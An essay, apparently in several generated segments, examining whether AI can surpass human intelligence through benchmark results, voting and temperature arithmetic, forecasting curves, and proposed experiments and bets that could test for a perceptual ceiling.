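AI models do less well on tests of office work. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model can use a computer to do long tasks. In June 2026, the benchmark's developers reported a score of 20.6%, counting only tasks completed in full. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures probably include credit for unfinished tasks, which would mean they aren't directly comparable to the 20.6%.

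Long tasks are unforgiving because errors multiply. Suppose a job has 30 steps and a system does each correctly 95% of the time, without noticing or fixing its mistakes. The chance that it gets through the whole job is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so a system that hardly ever makes a mistake on a single step would still fail four jobs in five. An employer who needs a tax form filed gets little benefit from one that is 95% complete.

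Newer models still have the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find and analyse figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. Human analysts make mistakes in spreadsheets too, and we can't say whether they are more reliable than the model without their scores on the same questions.

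High scores on puzzles don't settle whether AI can do most jobs. An EconoTimes article (2026) on Astra's two results makes this point about OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

### Which version of the argument do the scores test?

Astra's results don't show that text alone is enough for high ability, because Astra has had some perception and feedback. It operates computers by looking at the screen, OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, and models taking FrontierMath have been allowed to search the web and run code. The best evidence about text alone comes from older, weaker systems such as GPT-3. GPT-3's sums refuted Bender and Koller's specific prediction, but it was far below the human level in most respects.

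The results count against broad claims that a machine must perceive and live in the world as people do to surpass them at demanding intellectual work. Astra had no childhood and has no living body, and its only access to the world is through text, images and the results of its actions on a computer. It still learned new games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them.

These test results don't contradict narrower claims. Searle accepted from the start that a program's answers might be perfect. Denning's examples include playing the violin and dealing with other people, which none of these tests measure. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can excel at narrow tasks, and would presumably count a game with fixed rules as one.

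### Can a learner surpass its teachers?

Even a system that purely imitates people can surpass them. This contradicts another argument for a limit, which holds that language models can at best equal people because they learn from what people have written.

Imagine three advisers who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. You follow the majority. You will be right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

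0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is right 78.4% of the time, although no adviser is right more than 70% of the time. With eleven such advisers, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

A language model can do something similar because it learns from many people at once. If 70% of the writers in its training data would give one answer and 30% another, a model that has learned this perfectly assigns the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. What it then produces depends on a setting called temperature, T. The program picks answer i with a probability proportional to

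pᵢ^(1/T)

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to it. At T = 1 the program gives the more popular answer 70% of the time, like a writer chosen at random. At T = 0.5 it gives that answer about 84% of the time, and as T approaches 0 it gives it every time, which amounts to taking a vote.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer to predict moves in online games between players rated no higher than 1,000, roughly a beginner's level. At a low temperature, which favors the most probable moves, the model played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move in a position is often better than a given player's choice. The improvement did not appear when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, and the researchers suggested that those games were not varied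 enough.

The experiment matters because the model only imitated. The chess itself was not new, since AlphaZero had become far stronger than any person years earlier without studying human games.

Voting can't correct a mistake that all the advisers share. If they all learned from the same textbook, and its errors make them all wrong on one question in five, the majority can be right at most 80% of the time, however many advisers you add. Voting makes things worse where most people are wrong. If each of three independent advisers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. A model that picks the most popular answer will repeat a popular mistake more consistently than people do.

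Trial and error can go beyond what anyone in the training data knew, provided that something can check the results. If a system has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of finding a solution within 300 attempts. A checker identifies the solution, developers train the system on it, and its success rate rises, so the next round can start with harder problems. AlphaProof improved this way, using its own proofs.

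Software shares some of the advantages of mathematics, because a tester can run a program and see whether an attack works. According to PYMNTS, a specialised OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so the flaws can't have been in any record of what people knew. This shows that a system that began by learning from people can make discoveries they had missed, though it doesn't explain how the model learned to find the flaws.

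This method fails if p is zero, because no number of attempts will produce a success to learn from. It can also fail if the checker is wrong. If developers had trained a model on FrontierMath before Epoch corrected it, they would have rewarded it for some wrong answers. Other checks are accurate but slow. For example, finding out whether a drug prevents dementia can take decades.

The hardest cases for a machine that learns from human records are those where most experts share a mistake and there is no quick way to check. In the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A model trained on their journals would have learned that view, and taking a vote among its sources would only have reinforced it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. A machine that produced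 the same hypothesis would also have needed an experiment to test it, though a person could have carried it out.

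## What would be evidence for or against a ceiling?

Marshall could test his idea about ulcers because it implied something that could have turned out false. A claim that machines can't surpass human intelligence needs to do the same. Most of what machines have done so far is consistent with several such claims, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the claims imply different results.

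### Three hypotheses

1. Human perception is required. No machine without humanlike senses and a living body can pass the human level, whatever else engineers give it. Denning's view comes close to this.
2. Text is not enough. Text-only models can't pass the human level, but machines that learn from video or from their own actions can.
3. Perception only saves effort. A machine without senses learns more slowly or at greater cost, but nothing stops it from passing the human level.

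Browning and LeCun think text is not enough. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called systems that build their own world models the next frontier.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that text could be enough. In an interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network has to learn something about the process behind the text to predict it really well. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting text might take a model beyond human performance, because people could ask a smart enough network what a person of great insight would say. That argument assumes a network that is already "smart enough", and the dispute is over whether text alone can produce one.

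The hypotheses predict different things:

| Observation | Human perception is required | Text is not enough | Perception only saves effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text-only model passes people on a broad range of new tasks | Impossible | Impossible | Likely, given enough text and computing power |
| A model with cameras and a robot body passes people on the same tasks | Impossible | Likely in time | Likely in time |
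| Two models differ only in their input, and the text-only one stays behind however long both train | Possible, if both stop below people | Likely | Unlikely |
| The text-only model starts behind and catches up at the human level | Impossible | Impossible | Likely |
| A home robot on sale in 2026 fails to clear a table | Likely | Likely | Likely |

A robot's failure to clear a table is likely on every hypothesis, so it gives us little reason to prefer one. To use the other rows, researchers must decide in advance which tasks count and which people set the standard. "The human level" could mean a typical adult, the best specialist or, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would prefer, many people working together.

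### Why a plateau is hard to see

Suppose a text-only model's score on some test rises as its developers use more computing power, and that people average 90. Here are two invented formulas for the score:

with a ceiling at 80: 80 − 50 × 0.5^s

with no ceiling below 100: 100 − 70 × 0.643^s

where s is the number of times the developers have multiplied the computing power by ten. With the ceiling, each tenfold rise closes half of the remaining distance to 80. Without it, each closes about 36% of the remaining distance to 100.

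| Computing power | Ceiling at 80 | No ceiling below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.8 | 81.4 |
| 10,000 | 76.9 | 88.0 |

Real scores contain error, partly because a test has a limited number of questions. If a score can be off by 4 points in either direction, the first three scores can't separate the formulas, which are at most 3.6 points apart. The fourth score, at 1,000 times the original computing power, may not separate them either, because a score of 77.6 would fit both. The fifth score does, because it would be at most 80.9 with a ceiling and at least 84.0 under the other formula. But the fifth score requires 100 times as much computing power as the third.

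Shrinking gains don't reveal a ceiling either. Even without the ceiling, the gains shrink from 25 points to 16, 10 and 7, which someone could easily mistake for a score approaching a limit below the human average. One more tenfold rise would take the score to about 92. The score can never go above 100, but that is a limit of the test.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data say so little about a ceiling. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that speeds up, passes an inflection point and then levels off. The simplest kind follows

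rate of growth = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y is the level reached so far, k sets the speed and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so L has almost no effect on the growth. Early measurements therefore reveal k but not L, and a little noise can make estimates of L vary enormously. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that used a more sophisticated method and still predicted about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide in total. By the time they wrote, the true number was at least ten times as high.

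Forecasts about AI have the same difficulty. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had argued that time horizons were growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, in June 2025. The sigmoid had a much smaller average squared error than METR's curve, but they had chosen it by minimising that error, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the figures.

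Ge and colleagues said that the data alone could not rule out either curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's chart, extended to May 2026, still shows an exponential rise. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the sigmoid at the top of a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early. But a few more months of growth can't rule out a higher ceiling.

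Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown, which is more useful than a fitted curve. They suggested that gains from larger models had already levelled off, that training models to reason had kept progress going, and that gains from this training would level off too unless someone found another source of progress. *EdgeBench* (2026) likewise found that several S-shaped curves fitted its results almost equally well, and chose between them by considering what process could produce each. A comparable explanation for a ceiling caused by missing perception would identify information that no text contains and tasks that nobody can do without it.

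A real plateau in one design isn't evidence that other designs will plateau. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes one training run that improves quickly but levels off low, and another that improves slowly but ends higher. Even a small change in training may affect whether scores level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Over the first 200 steps, a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising both fitted the scores almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, the mathematics-only copy's scores stayed closer to the rising curve, while the other copy's levelled off on several tests.

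*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sensibly accepts a fitted limit only where the curve has already flattened, and only for the pool of samples tested.

### Models that differ only in their senses

The most direct test is to train pairs of models with the same design, training method and text, and to give one model in each pair images, video or touch data as well. Researchers have done this with small models, where pictures helped mainly when text was scarce. To look for a ceiling, they would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes and plot each kind of model's scores against the computing power used in training. If missing perception only makes learning less efficient, the text-only models will reach the same scores but need more computing power, perhaps ten times as much. If text is not enough, their scores will level off at a point that the other models pass.

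The model with pictures also receives more data, which might help regardless of what the data contains. To check this, researchers could train a third model on the same pictures paired with the wrong captions. Any gain this model shows over the text-only model can't come from connecting words with the things they describe. The shared text should exclude descriptions written by vision models, because those descriptions would pass visual information to the text-only model, and the test questions should contain no images.

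Suppose two models are trained the same way, except that one gets only text and the other also gets perceptual data, such as video. If the text-only model stopped improving through several more tenfold increases in scale while the other surpassed people, that would be strong evidence that perception does more than make learning more efficient. If the text-only model surpassed people too, that would refute Browning and LeCun's claim that training on language alone can't produce human-level intelligence. If either model surpassed people, that would show that human perception isn't required.

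Experiments that train models on little data can't replace this one. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) concludes, partly from research on language models trained on child-sized amounts of data, that language alone is not enough to build thinking machines. But we would also expect such models to learn less than children do if perception only saves effort.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

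*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a good way to test learning in new environments. A person or a model first explores a small grid world without any reward, and can restart it to try something again. The researchers then alter the world and ask the participant to fill in a hidden part of the scene, notice when the rules have changed, or plan how to reach a given arrangement. Participants know the kind of task in advance but not the exact goal, so learning a single winning routine isn't enough. The 517 people tested did far better than five leading models of the time.

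A physical version could use a room full of purpose-built devices with unfamiliar levers, catches and weights. Some human participants should remotely control the same robot as the AI, so that a clumsy gripper handicaps both. Others should use their own hands, to show what people can do without the robot.

Developers could spoil the test by training a model on similar rooms, so the organisers should keep the designs secret. They should also fix which software and memory the model may use. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that two settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

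If a machine with cameras but no living body matched people at physical tasks in many unfamiliar rooms, it would be hard to argue that physical skill requires human perception. That view would become more plausible if machines kept failing for many years at tasks people could do by controlling the same robot, despite new sensors and designs. A text-only model could take part only by reading reports of the room, so it would rely on the perception of whoever wrote them.

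### Questions with no recorded answer

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that a language model's knowledge is "strictly confined" to its training record. If so, these models should fail at scientific tasks whose answers aren't in any human record. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems taken from papers published before and after the models' training data ended, and found that the agents faltered on the later ones. This may be because the agents remembered something about the earlier papers, or because the later problems were harder. To tell whether the agents were below the human level, we would need to compare them with researchers who hadn't read the papers.

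A publication date doesn't guarantee that a model has never encountered the answer. *IdeaScientist* (2026) blocked its system from looking up papers published from January 2026 onwards. To check whether models already knew such papers, its developers gave five models ten titles each and asked what the papers contained. They acknowledge that models might still have known some of the papers used in the test.

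Another approach is to train a model only on old writing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model and tests it with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests that later text has leaked into the training data. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so researchers could give the model the physics of 1913 and ask it to derive the theory. Success would be strong evidence against a ceiling on text-only models, provided the questions didn't give the theory away. Failure would be weak evidence for a ceiling, because almost no physicist of 1913 could have derived the theory either, and far less text survives from before that date than modern models learn from.

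The best way to avoid leaks is to ask about experiments that nobody has run yet. Models and specialists would record their forecasts before a laboratory ran the experiments. If a text-only model without tools regularly beat the specialists in many fields, both kinds of ceiling would look much less likely, at least for science. If text-only models never beat a typical specialist, however large they became, but models that could run their own experiments did, this would support the view that text is not enough. The organisers would need to record which tools each model uses, since a model that runs simulations is not relying on text alone.

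### Learning from equal experience

The University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence’s limited ‘intelligence’* (2026) points out that a child can learn to tell cats from dogs after a few examples, while AI models need tens of thousands of images. But the child, like LeCun's teenage driver, already has plenty of practice at seeing. Modern chatbots' advantage is in reading, since they start a new task having read more than anyone could in a lifetime.

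ARC Prize defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. It warns that if an AI system has knowledge about a task that people lack, its score measures its developers' cleverness. A fair test would therefore need a subject that is new to both people and AI, with the same number of examples or hours of practice for each. The games in ARC-AGI-3 partly meet this standard, since they contain no language, trivia or cultural symbols, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*.

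If machines learned new physical skills with as little practice as people need, that would be strong evidence against the view that human perception is required. Slow learning would be much weaker evidence for a ceiling, because we would also expect it if perception only reduced the amount of practice needed. A slow learner can still end up ahead with enough practice, as AlphaZero did at Go. Slow learning would limit a machine permanently only where it couldn't get more practice.

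### How far one result should move you

Suppose you think it equally likely that human perception is required and that perception only saves effort, leaving aside the view that text is not enough. A new model then sets a record on a mathematics test. You would have given this a 95% chance if perception only saves effort. You would have given it a 90% chance even if human perception is required for human-level intelligence overall, because machines were already good at mathematics. The probability that perception only saves effort is now

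(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The record might be a great achievement, but it should barely change your mind, because you expected it on either view.

Suppose you give a robot a 40% chance of matching people at housework in unfamiliar homes within five years if perception only saves effort, and a 2% chance if human perception is required. A success would raise the probability that perception only saves effort from 50% to about 95%, and a failure would lower it to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but people on both sides could write down their own before a test, so that they couldn't as easily decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

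### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, made this kind of commitment in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. They agree that if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027, this would be "strong evidence" that it had become general.

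If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. The stakes favour Marcus unless Brundage's chance of winning is above 10/11 (about 91%). Brundage and Marcus deliberately left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so even a clear win for Brundage would not show whether machines can match people's physical skills.

Other statements are less definite about what would be enough. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize team wrote of the gap its tests measure, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but not sufficient. So Mike Knoop, a co-founder, did not contradict the team when he wrote after Astra's results that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

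Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's condition, that machines take part in embodied, collective thinking, is also open to interpretation. They say that AI systems don't cooperate, negotiate meaning, form social bonds or reason together about morals. Researchers could test some of this by adding AI systems to teams of people and measuring what the teams achieve. Social bonds would be harder to test, because people may disagree about whether a machine's behaviour can ever show that it has one.

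### When no result would count

Someone who thinks perception only saves effort can blame every failure on a shortage of text or computing power. To make a forecast, they have to name an amount, such as that a text-only model will outperform people on a stated set of tasks before its training uses 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest model. Someone who thinks human perception is required must say in advance which sensors would count as humanlike. Otherwise they could explain away any machine's success by counting its cameras as humanlike.

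Definitions can also make a claim untestable. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) objects to the word "surpass" on the grounds that human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs and wants. The Gresham College lecture distinguishes competence from intelligence "as human beings live it".

If intelligence includes felt human experience by definition, no performance can show that a machine has matched it. A machine with no feelings that found a cure for dementia and ran a hospital well would still fall short of human intelligence. This definition may be useful for describing what is distinctive about human life. But under it, the claim that AI can't surpass human intelligence doesn't predict what machines can do, so it gives a doctor worried about losing work no reason to feel safer.
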